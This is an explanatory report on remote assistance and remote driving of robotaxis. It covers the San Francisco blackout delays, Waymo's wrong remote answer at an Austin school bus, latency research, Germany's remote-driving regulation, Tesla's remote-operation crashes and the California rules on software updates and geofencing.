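A problem affecting one vehicle in six can slow down the answers for the whole fleet. Suppose 500 of the vehicles are in a city where the traffic lights have failed, and each sends a request every two minutes, for a total of 250 requests a minute. The other 2,500 vehicles still send one every half hour, which adds about 83 a minute. Handling all these requests takes about 111 agents.

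Waymo's letter says that the company plans staffing from past requests by city and time of day and from its forecasts of trips and mileage. This works well when vehicles get stuck for unrelated reasons, because a busy hour in one city often coincides with a quiet one elsewhere, but poorly when one event stops hundreds of vehicles within minutes.

The published staffing figures are of little use for estimating how often Waymos need help. If each of the 70 agents answered a request every 20 seconds around the clock, they would give about 2.1 million answers a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. The agents could therefore answer at most about one request every two miles, but the true rate could be one every 200.

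### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve round them.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but requests for confirmation surged.

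In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, Waymo (2026) gives a timeline. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they show how the delays spread:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already out, but Waymo's cars cope |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
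| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise far above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo about a stalled car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about a Waymo that is blocking the way to a fire |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car near the fire |
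| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone in total. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor then contacted the company directly. In a similar earlier case, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

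829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, totalling at least 53 hours of standing still. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, not vehicles. Waymo warns that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

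In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually continued by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times. It said emergency workers had moved two cars, but the city counted at least four. The city's minimum is probably more reliable, because Waymo might not learn about every car that a firefighter moves. San Francisco recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

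The queue example helps explain why cars that could handle a dark junction still blocked the streets. Each car requested confirmation as a precaution, but hundreds did so at about the same time, and a car waiting at a junction could hold up others. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked one another, and that clearing the jam might have required moving certain cars first. Agents who deal with one car at a time may not see which car to move first.

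Waymo has not published how many requests came in, how many agents were on duty that evening or how long they took to answer, so nobody outside the company can check the explanation in detail. At a regulatory conference in January, its representative attributed the delays to the backlog, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company first treated the number of stops as confidential, then disclosed it three weeks later. When the regulator asked whether any stopped cars had passengers, Waymo described how passengers can get help and leave a car, but gave no number.

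### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since set up an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. In the queue example, this would mean fewer requests, which can work much faster than calling in more agents. But it also removes a human check, so the cars make more decisions without human confirmation at junctions where other drivers may be confused too.

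At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that the agents' location had not contributed to the problem. This is plausible, since a fraction of a second of network delay can't explain a wait of several minutes. City officials asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, but its representative would not commit to this at the hearing. The San Francisco transport authority (SFCTA) said that Waymo and the city agreed that companies rely too much on emergency workers to move disabled cars.

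Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025). An earthquake could damage roads and mobile networks as well as the power supply. Marking an area as dark would not help a car find a way round rubble, and a remote agent could not help if the connection had failed.

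### A wrong answer in Austin

In San Francisco, the answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, an agent answered in time but was wrong.

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. A Waymo with nobody on board was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next:

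1. The Waymo stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars going the same way as the bus drove past it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by humans. The Waymo is the only one known to have stopped first and then continued because a person gave it the wrong information. It would have obeyed the law if it had stayed stopped.

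The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo says its system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Markey's office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt these assurances.

A vehicle's checks on remote advice protect it better against a bad path than against a false statement about its surroundings. It can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, however, the question was whether the signals were on, which the software could not reliably establish itself, so it could not reliably check the answer either.

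Waymo could reduce this risk by asking a second agent whenever a mistake might endanger children, or by keeping the car stationary if its estimate conflicts with the agent's answer. Both would cause more delays, and asking a second agent would also lengthen the queue. But an unnecessary half-minute wait at a stopped school bus seems a minor drawback.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent is less likely to have lacked an American licence because the NTSB places the agent in Michigan, where Waymo's licence policy for overseas staff would not apply. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, since the bus was standing still with its signals on. The agent may have misread the image, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. Waymo records every exchange, so investigators can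 trace the answer "No" to a person, but they can't tell from the record why the agent gave it.

### The federal investigations

The Austin error was one of a series. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after another Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to children who were getting off. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but Austin's school district reported further cases in January.

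The NTSB announced its own investigation later that month. By then, Waymos had illegally passed school buses in Austin at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Waymo replied that none of these incidents had caused a collision and that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. A low error rate is relevant, but the failure kept recurring after a recall, which suggests that the update did not fully solve the problem. The NTSB has published the agent's role only for the 12 January case, so it is unclear how many of the others involved human advice.

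Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another case, on 25 March. In early September 2026, the NTSB still described its account of the January case as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean publication between January 2027 and January 2028.

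### Rules for remote assistance

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary guide that covers topics such as training. Aurora says it follows the guide, and TÜV SÜD checked Waymo's programme against it. Zoox's federal exemption for its vehicle without a steering wheel expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements for that company.

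California goes further. Zoox's letter refers to a state requirement for training remote staff, and Nuro says the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based agents before adding them to the company's permits. In April 2026 the department adopted new regulations, which the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018. Manufacturers must now report when vehicles become immobilised, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The department can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed when safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

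The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). A state law, AB 1777, requires companies, from the same date, to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on such a line. But a quick answer doesn't guarantee that remote staff can move the car. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the March hearing that they sometimes can't, and that firefighters then have to move it themselves.

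San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a company's fleet grows. Companies would have to consult the city on the plans, test them in joint exercises and disclose where their cars stop and for how long. This proposal addresses the blackout more directly than a phone rule, because an exercise could simulate hundreds of requests at once and show whether the company has enough agents.

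The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 31 March that he would soon introduce a federal bill to set standards for where agents work, how long signals may take and what qualifications agents need, and to require companies to report on their operations. The reports would make it possible to compare how much companies depend on remote staff. The standards for location and delay would probably not have prevented the error in Austin, where the agent was already in the United States, and they would not have shortened the queue in San Francisco. The announcement does not mention a minimum number of agents for emergencies.

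## How a vehicle is driven from a distance

A remote driver, unlike the agent who answered "No" in Austin, steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle over a network, and has to cope with the network's delay throughout.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a remote driver is bringing an empty car down a residential street when a child runs into the road. Several things have to happen before the car slows down:

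1. A camera on the car records the child.
2. A computer in the car encodes the video, which means compressing it so that it fits through the mobile network.
3. The network carries the video to the control room.
4. A computer there decodes it and shows it on a screen.
5. The driver notices the child and presses the brake pedal.
6. The network carries the command back to the car.
7. The actuators, the parts that physically move the brakes and steering, carry it out.

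In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured parts of this loop in Luxembourg City with a converted electric Kia. An ordinary 5G smartphone connected the car to a commercial network. To time the video, they placed a running clock in front of the car's camera, put the remote screen next to the clock and filmed both. The difference between the time on the clock and the time on the screen is the delay from camera to screen, which engineers call glass-to-glass latency.

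| Part of the loop | Average | Extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera to screen | 202 ms | About 150 to over 300 ms |
| Command to the car and reply back | 47 ms | About 30 to 120 ms |
| Steering response, including the network | Low, no average given | Up to 750 ms |

The network probably caused only a small part of the 202-millisecond video delay, because a block of test data made the round trip in about 28 milliseconds. Most of the delay must have come from the camera, the compression and the screen, so a company could reduce it more with better video equipment than with a faster connection.

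These figures are rough because the clock method is accurate only to about 50 milliseconds. They also come from one city district where the network lost no data. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) cites research on commercial 5G networks in which the longest delays varied. These occasional long delays are the most likely to surprise a driver, but they may not show up in an average.

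### How far the car travels in the meantime

If a command takes half of the 47-millisecond round trip, the video and the command together take about 225 milliseconds. With a slightly longer delay of 250 milliseconds, a car travels

- at 10 mph (4.5 metres per second), 4.5 × 0.25 ≈ 1.1 m;
- at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), 13.9 × 0.25 ≈ 3.5 m.

The driver also needs time to react and then stop the car. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

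| Distance travelled | At 10 mph | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| During the delay | 1.1 m | 3.5 m |
| During the driver's reaction | 4.5 m | 13.9 m |
| While braking | 2.0 m | 19.3 m |
| Total | 7.6 m | 36.7 m |

At 50 km/h, the delay adds 3.5 metres to the stopping distance, only about a tenth of what a driver in the car would need. But where a driver on board would have stopped just short of the child, the remotely driven car would still be travelling at about 21 km/h when it hit the child.

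### What delay does to steering

Delay impairs steering more than braking because the driver has to keep correcting the steering. If the car drifts right, the remote driver turns the wheel left, but the screen keeps showing the drift for another quarter of a second. The driver may think the correction was too small and turn further. The car then swings too far left, and the next correction is likely to be too large as well.

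People can compensate for delay by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a small mobile robot with delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Judging by the statistics, ten people took part, each at six levels of delay. They drove more slowly as the delay rose, but still strayed further from the path. They did not slow down significantly more between 400 and 500 milliseconds, and the researchers suggest that people can compensate only for delays of up to about 400 milliseconds. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small further slowdown. The limit may also differ for a car, which is much harder to stop than a small robot.

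A remote driver may be unable to keep a vehicle in its lane even at walking pace. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), an operator without assistance did worse as delay and speed increased, and eventually left the lane. The small laboratory vehicle moved at 0.65 to 1.2 metres per second in the track tests.

*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) reports much longer delays in a third experiment, in which a paralysed man drove through a brain implant. The average lag between his command and the visible movement was 200 milliseconds in a simulated town, 750 milliseconds on a real obstacle course and 1,333 milliseconds at a test site called Mcity. His scores, adjusted for the length of the route, fell as the lag increased, with a correlation of −0.95. But he was the only participant, and the three courses differed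 in other ways, so the lag may not explain all of the difference. Remote driving also lets this man exercise agency, because he can control a car that he could not operate with his hands.

A varying delay is probably harder to handle than a constant one with the same average. If the delay is always 200 milliseconds, a driver at 20 km/h can learn to start each turn about 1.1 metres early. If it jumps between 150 and 300 milliseconds, as the video delay did in Luxembourg, the right starting point moves by 0.8 metres. The driver can't anticipate this, because a late image looks just like a fresh one. At Mcity, the longest lag was also the most variable, with a standard deviation of 530 milliseconds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variability from that of length.

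Delay also affects workload, because the driver has to remember which commands the car has not yet carried out. Testouri and colleagues expect the slow steering response in their car to add to the driver's mental load, but they did not measure this.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey bases its warning about 300 milliseconds on a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The robot experiment suggests that performance declines gradually, so a company can't assume that 290 milliseconds is safe just because it is below the limit.

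### What the screen leaves out

A remote driver has to infer from the video what a driver in the car would feel, such as the car leaning in a bend or the tyres touching a kerb. Testouri and colleagues gave their driver a moving seat and a steering wheel with force feedback, but such equipment costs money, and the sensations still arrive with a delay.

Remote drivers also find it harder to judge distance. Two eyes see a nearby object from slightly different angles, which helps people estimate how far away it is, but an ordinary screen shows both eyes the same image. This matters most when the car has to pass close to something, which is the kind of situation where automated cars get stuck.

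Germany's regulation on remote driving, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), addresses some of these gaps. For cars and vans, the screens must show at least 210 degrees of the surroundings horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. The camera in Luxembourg covered 170 degrees, so a cyclist coming up beside the car could have been out of view. If the driver can't clearly see the edges of the vehicle, the display must mark them. The control station must also play the sounds around the vehicle so that the driver can tell where they come from, and nobody may switch them off.

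When a remote driver joins, they see only the present scene. Someone who had been in the car might remember a cyclist who is now hidden behind a lorry, or know that the car has already tried twice to get past. The company could replay the last half-minute of video, but the passenger would have to wait another half-minute.

### When the connection weakens or breaks

The German regulation normally allows a total of 0.2 seconds for the video to reach the screen and the command to reach the actuators. If the delay grows, a signal has to alert the driver, and the system has to display a lower speed:

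new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ current delay.

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 50 × 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 40 km/h. At that speed, the car travels 2.8 metres during the delay, the same distance as at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The driver has to slow down to the new speed safely. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the car reaches 40 km/h, the system repeats the calculation and gets 32 km/h, then 26. A connection that stays slightly too slow would eventually bring the car almost to a standstill.

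If the connection breaks, the car has to detect this itself and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation requires it to stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights, without endangering anyone else. A remotely driven car therefore needs some automation of its own, although this can be less capable than a Level 3 car's.

A car that simply brakes as hard as it can may cause a crash. Suppose the connection fails at 50 km/h while another car is following one second behind, a gap of about 14 metres. Its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The result depends on how hard the remotely driven car brakes:

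- at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 12 metres, and the following driver would need about 7 metres more than he has;
- at 3 metres per second squared, it takes 32 metres to stop, and the following driver has about 13 metres to spare.

But the gentler stop takes 4.6 seconds, during which no human is driving. If a pedestrian steps out, only the car's own sensors can prevent a collision. The regulation therefore also requires an emergency braking system that does not depend on the remote driver, and lane-keeping assistance on motorways.

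The place where the car stops can be as dangerous as the braking. The law firm Bird & Bird writes in *Germany* that it expects authorities to pay particular attention to radio coverage in tunnels and in streets between tall buildings. A tunnel is one of the worst places to leave a stationary car, and the Waymo that stopped beyond a ramp on US 101 showed how quickly other drivers can get into an accident. Under the German rules, remote driving may resume only when someone has identified and dealt with the cause of the stop. If the cause is a dead spot in a tunnel, somebody may have to walk to the car and drive it out.

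### Ways to reduce the danger

The simplest remedy is to drive slowly, but experts disagree about how slowly. Testouri and colleagues advise staying below 20 km/h. The German regulation allows up to 80 km/h, and with a delay of 225 milliseconds its formula would initially give 71 km/h. Part of the difference is due to the slow steering of the car in Luxembourg. The regulation's time limit runs only until the command reaches the actuators, so it doesn't include the time they take to turn the wheels. A low speed limit also has drawbacks, because a car doing 20 km/h on a main road holds up traffic and may tempt other drivers into risky overtaking.

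Software can also use the last image and the commands already on their way to the car to estimate where it is now, and draw its predicted position or path on the driver's screen. The German regulation permits such a drawing as a way to display the delay, and requires the screen to show the car's trajectory and total stopping distance, including the distance travelled during the delay. These displays give the driver more to look at. They also predict the car's movements better than people's, because the delayed video will not yet show, for example, that a child started running 0.2 seconds ago.

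*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) and *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) present methods of compensating for delay that were tested in simulators. Each study had nine drivers with an average age of 22. In the eye-movement experiment, the drivers tried each of three control methods at five levels of delay, plus a baseline without delay. They repeated each of these 16 tasks three times, for a total of 48 runs per person.

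This design is good for comparing methods because every driver uses all of them. But the experiment on predicted trajectories excluded runs with an average speed below 18 km/h. People naturally slow down to cope with delay, so the experiment shows little about cautious drivers who would crawl past an obstacle.

The vehicle's software can also handle more of the driving. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, the operator chose a heading and a speed, and software turned them into a trajectory for the vehicle to follow. Deviations still grew with delay and speed, but they were much smaller than without the system, and the vehicle's speed was smoother. However, as more decisions are left to the software, the arrangement becomes closer to remote assistance, and the operator can do less if the software misinterprets the scene.

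A car can also prepare for a lost connection by planning a stopping path in advance and updating it as the car moves. At 50 km/h with gentle braking, this path needs about 32 metres of clear road. Dense traffic may not leave that much room, so the remote driver would have to go more slowly or leave a larger gap, which other drivers tend to fill. The path also goes out of date if the car's sensors miss something.

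### Who drives cars this way

Tesla told Markey in a March 2026 letter that it allows its remote staff to drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Because Tesla's staff can drive the vehicles, the delay, which Tesla did not disclose to Markey, matters more than it would for a company whose staff only advise.

Waymo has a much narrower function. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that a trained Waymo employee can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, to clear a traffic lane. At that speed, the car would take about 11 seconds to cover 10 metres and would move 22 centimetres in a quarter of a second. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the function outside training, so nobody used it to clear the streets during the San Francisco blackout two months earlier. The function may not have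 been ready, or the company may have considered it too risky at a dark junction.

Some companies offer remote driving as a service in itself, not as a backup for automation. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* reports that the German regulation will allow Vay, a car-sharing company from Berlin, to have its remote drivers deliver rental cars to customers' doors. The customer can drive the car like any other, so the remote driver takes no control away from them. They also gain some freedom because they no longer have to walk to the car.

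The German government has wider uses in mind, including taxis, local public transport and help for automated vehicles in complex traffic, according to electrive's *Germany to establish legal framework for remote-controlled vehicles* (2025). A taxi passenger would depend on the remote driver for the whole trip, much as they depend on a driver in the front seat today, but could not physically reach the driver to get their attention.

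### Crashes under remote control

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Tesla's reports include five in which a remote operator was driving:

| When and where | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A kerb, then a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
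| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The July 2025 crash caused a minor injury. In both early cases, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help, according to Electrek (2026). The monitor was at the wheel and there were no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The two August crashes damaged only property, and those cars carried no passengers either.

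Delay alone is unlikely to explain all five collisions. At 9 mph, a car covers a metre in a quarter of a second, which could be enough to hit a barricade. At 0.4 mph, it covers less than 5 centimetres in that time. The car in Dallas was between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, and the one in Austin was between a utility pole and the dumpster. The operators may therefore have misjudged the gap or been unable to see the edges of their cars, but the cause is not clear from the published accounts.

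Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the company's reports since July 2025. Remote operators were driving in about 12% of them. The newsletter finds no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Staff at those two companies rarely or never drive remotely, so the absence of such crashes is expected and doesn't show that Tesla's operators are worse at remote driving.

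Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so the crash rate per takeover is unknown. Five crashes in 100 takeovers would be alarming, but in 50,000 takeovers they would amount to one in 10,000. In at least four of the five cases, the car had already stopped or could not continue when an operator took over, so operators also start with the hardest situations.

Outsiders learned about the first two crashes only in May 2026, ten months after the car hit the fence, when Tesla published crash descriptions it had asked NHTSA to withhold as confidential. The reports on those two crashes did not mention a remote operator in the field for driver type. According to Motorhead, all five reports list the automated system as engaged, although their descriptions show a human driving. Anyone who relied on that listing would have blamed the software for a person's mistake.

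### Who counts as the driver in Germany

The German regulation took effect on 1 December 2025. It treats the remote person as the driver as long as they control the car or are supposed to. Someone who leaves the desk during a trip therefore remains the driver, and the car has to stop itself when the system detects that the seat is empty.

The requirements for remote drivers are stricter than those for ordinary ones. A remote driver must:

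- be at least 21 and have held the right class of European licence for three years without a break;
- be an employee of the vehicle's keeper and sit in Germany;
- meet the same health standards as people who drive passengers for a living;
- have no more than three penalty points;
- complete training that covers delay, video errors and motion sickness from screens;
- pass a breath test for alcohol before each shift;
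- drive only one vehicle at a time and keep to the legal rest periods.

These rules exclude contractors abroad, whom Waymo uses for remote assistance. The rule of one car per driver also limits the savings. A company with 3,000 moving cars would need 3,000 remote drivers at once, compared with Waymo's about 70 remote-assistance agents.

The vehicle's keeper needs approval for each vehicle and each operating area, and the insurance must cover the remote driver's liability. A sign on the side window has to identify the car as remotely driven and give an emergency phone number.

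The car must alert passengers by sight and sound when remote driving begins, and a display must keep informing them while it lasts. The steering wheel and pedals must not respond to passengers, unless the keeper has planned for someone on board to take over. Passengers and the remote driver each have an emergency stop switch, which makes the car carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

Making the remote person the driver gives the police and the courts someone to hold responsible, but that person has less control than a driver in the seat. If the video freezes just as a cyclist swerves, the remote driver can't brake in time, and it would be unfair to blame them. The regulation requires keepers to store data from each trip, which should at least help investigators work out whether the video froze or the driver wasn't paying attention.

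The rules are an experiment and expire at the end of November 2030. Each keeper has to fund independent research on how remote driving affects traffic safety and the remote drivers. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the first could appear in December 2028.

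## What manufacturers, fleet operators and authorities can do to a vehicle remotely

A remote driver moves one car at a time, but a manufacturer can change how thousands of its cars drive. In California, a fire chief can order an operator to keep its whole driverless fleet out of a neighbourhood. The people who give these commands have usually never seen the vehicle or its user, and they rarely need the user's agreement.

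| Power | Who gives the command | What a moving vehicle does | Does the user find out? | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how the vehicle drives | Manufacturer | Must be parked if updating on the move is unsafe* | The manufacturer must be able to inform a user before and after* | Only if the manufacturer offers a choice |
| Withdrawing a function | Manufacturer or operator, sometimes on a regulator's order | Depends on the design | As above, if the company uses an update | Usually not |
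| Locking or immobilising | Anyone with remote access, such as a fleet company | Depends on the design | When the car won't start, at the latest | No |
| Stopping a fleet | Operator, or a regulator through the company's permit | Finishes its trip, parks or stops | The company decides | No |
| Closing an area | Emergency officials, through the manufacturer (California) | Leaves the area or drives round it | The company decides | No |

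*Under UN Regulation 156.

### How an update reaches a car

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets rules for vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The regulation comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission under which governments agree on common vehicle rules.

Suppose a manufacturer wants its cars to brake earlier for pedestrians. Under the regulation, the update goes through these steps:

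1. Engineers identify the cars that should get it and check that it fits their last known hardware and software.
2. They assess whether it changes anything the authorities approved, or adds a function that the car did not have at the time. If so, the approval authority may ask for more tests.
3. The company tests the update and records its purpose and the systems it affects.
4. Before installing it, the company must be able to tell the user what it is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile.
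5. The car installs the update only if it has enough power to finish. If driving during the installation could be unsafe, the car must not be drivable.
6. If the installation fails, the car returns to the old version or enters a safe state.
7. Afterwards, the company must be able to tell the user whether the update worked and what has changed.

These duties to inform are weaker than they appear. The manufacturer has to show that the user "is able to be informed", so an unread message on a screen could be enough. Under the UN's definitions (2021), a "vehicle user" can be a driver, an owner, or an employee of the fleet manager or manufacturer. A taxi company could therefore notify its staff without telling its riders. None of the steps includes a right to refuse. Governments have since adopted changes connected with a newer series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend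 document WP.29/2025/142*, so some details may differ for newer models.

### One recall, 3,067 vehicles

In the United States, a safety recall can consist entirely of new software, as in Waymo's December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles over how they drove around school buses. A recall for a faulty part normally depends on owners taking their cars to a workshop, and some never do. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it could change the software without asking individual owners or riders.

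A fleet that drives about four million miles a week shows how much this speed is worth. Suppose the old software makes a certain dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles. The fleet then makes it

4,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 40 times a week,

and an update that works prevents all 40. But if the update introduces a new mistake that is just as frequent, every car starts making it at once. A company that needs three days to notice and reverse the change would cause about 17 of these mistakes in the meantime.

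A company can reduce this risk by updating 5% of its cars first. A new mistake would occur about twice a week, and the engineers could stop the update before it reached the rest. But the other 95% would together keep making the old mistake 38 times a week. Whether to update in stages depends on how dangerous the old mistake is and how well the company has tested the fix.

Waymo's recall did not end the problem. In one later case, a remote agent made the error. New driving software can't correct such a mistake unless it changes when the car requests help or whether it accepts the agent's reply. An update can reach every vehicle within days, but only further driving shows whether it has removed the hazard.

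### When an update overturns experience

Drivers and other road users learn how a vehicle behaves by watching it, and an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. Since the San Francisco blackout, Waymo can let its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer human confirmations. A driver who learned in December that a Waymo will wait for minutes at such a junction might now pull out in front of one that is about to go.

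The owner of a private car has a similar problem. Drivers may not notice a rare failure, such as a mistake at one roundabout in 100, for weeks. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, many drivers will get a new version before they have seen the old one's weakness. The new version may have a different weakness, so their months of smooth driving are weak evidence of how it will behave.

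An improvement can also be dangerous for a while. Suppose a car used to enter a certain bend too fast, so its driver got into the habit of braking hard just before it. After an update, the car slows down by itself, but the driver still brakes out of habit and surprises the lorry driver behind. To know which habit to drop, she would have needed a notice as specific as "The car now slows to 80 km/h before sharp bends", rather than "improved performance in bends". Regulation 156 requires information about changes to the vehicle's functions, but a learned driving policy may change in ways that its engineers can't describe so simply.

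### Withdrawing a function and locking a car

A manufacturer can also use an update to switch a function off. The owner of a Level 2 car then mostly loses comfort and money, since she can still drive by hand. The timing matters more than the loss, because she would have to take over at once if the steering assistance disappeared on a motorway. Switching the function off only when the car is parked avoids this.

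The owner of a Cybercab, which has no manual controls, would lose much more. If Tesla ended the monthly subscription for the automation after a missed payment, or a regulator forced the company to suspend the software, the car could not move.

An immobiliser keeps a car from starting. An owner might use one remotely after a theft, and a rental company might do so when a customer doesn't return a car. Preventing a parked car from starting is usually physically safe, though it could strand someone on a cold night or in front of an attacker. Stopping a car in traffic endangers everyone around it. A car without automation can't pull over by itself, so someone who cut its power remotely would depend on the driver to steer it to a safe place. That driver may be a thief, or may be too drunk or ill to do it.

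### Stopping a fleet

An operator can stop a whole fleet by refusing new trips, sending cars back to the depot, having them park or having them halt where they are. Only halting in place stops every car at once, and it is usually the worst choice. If all 829 Waymos that drove in the affected area during the San Francisco blackout had halted at the same moment, each would have become an obstacle. Suspending the service that evening kept new riders out of the cars but did not clear the cars from the streets.

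A regulator usually acts through the company's permit. Under its 2026 rules, the California DMV can restrict where a fleet drives, as in the freeway ban on Waymo, and in what weather. Such a ban need not strand anyone, because the cars can still take other roads. Police can also cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

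### Closing an area within two minutes

The amended text of the California Legislature's *CA AB1777* lets an emergency official send the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", an electronic notice that marks an area on the map. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. Each driverless vehicle must also have a two-way voice link so that a firefighter standing next to it can speak to a remote human operator.

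The California DMV's rules contain the same two-minute duty, which took effect in July 2026. It would have been useful in the blackout, when dispatchers waited on hold with Waymo. A company whose cars violate the closure may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to a DMV statement reported by California Insider.

The deadline applies to the company's instruction, and the cars may need longer to carry it out. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could drive into the area before the order reaches it. A car already inside may be blocked by fire hoses in front and traffic behind. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the same rules open the state's roads to driverless vehicles weighing over 10,001 pounds. A large truck is harder to turn round in a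 narrow street than a taxi.

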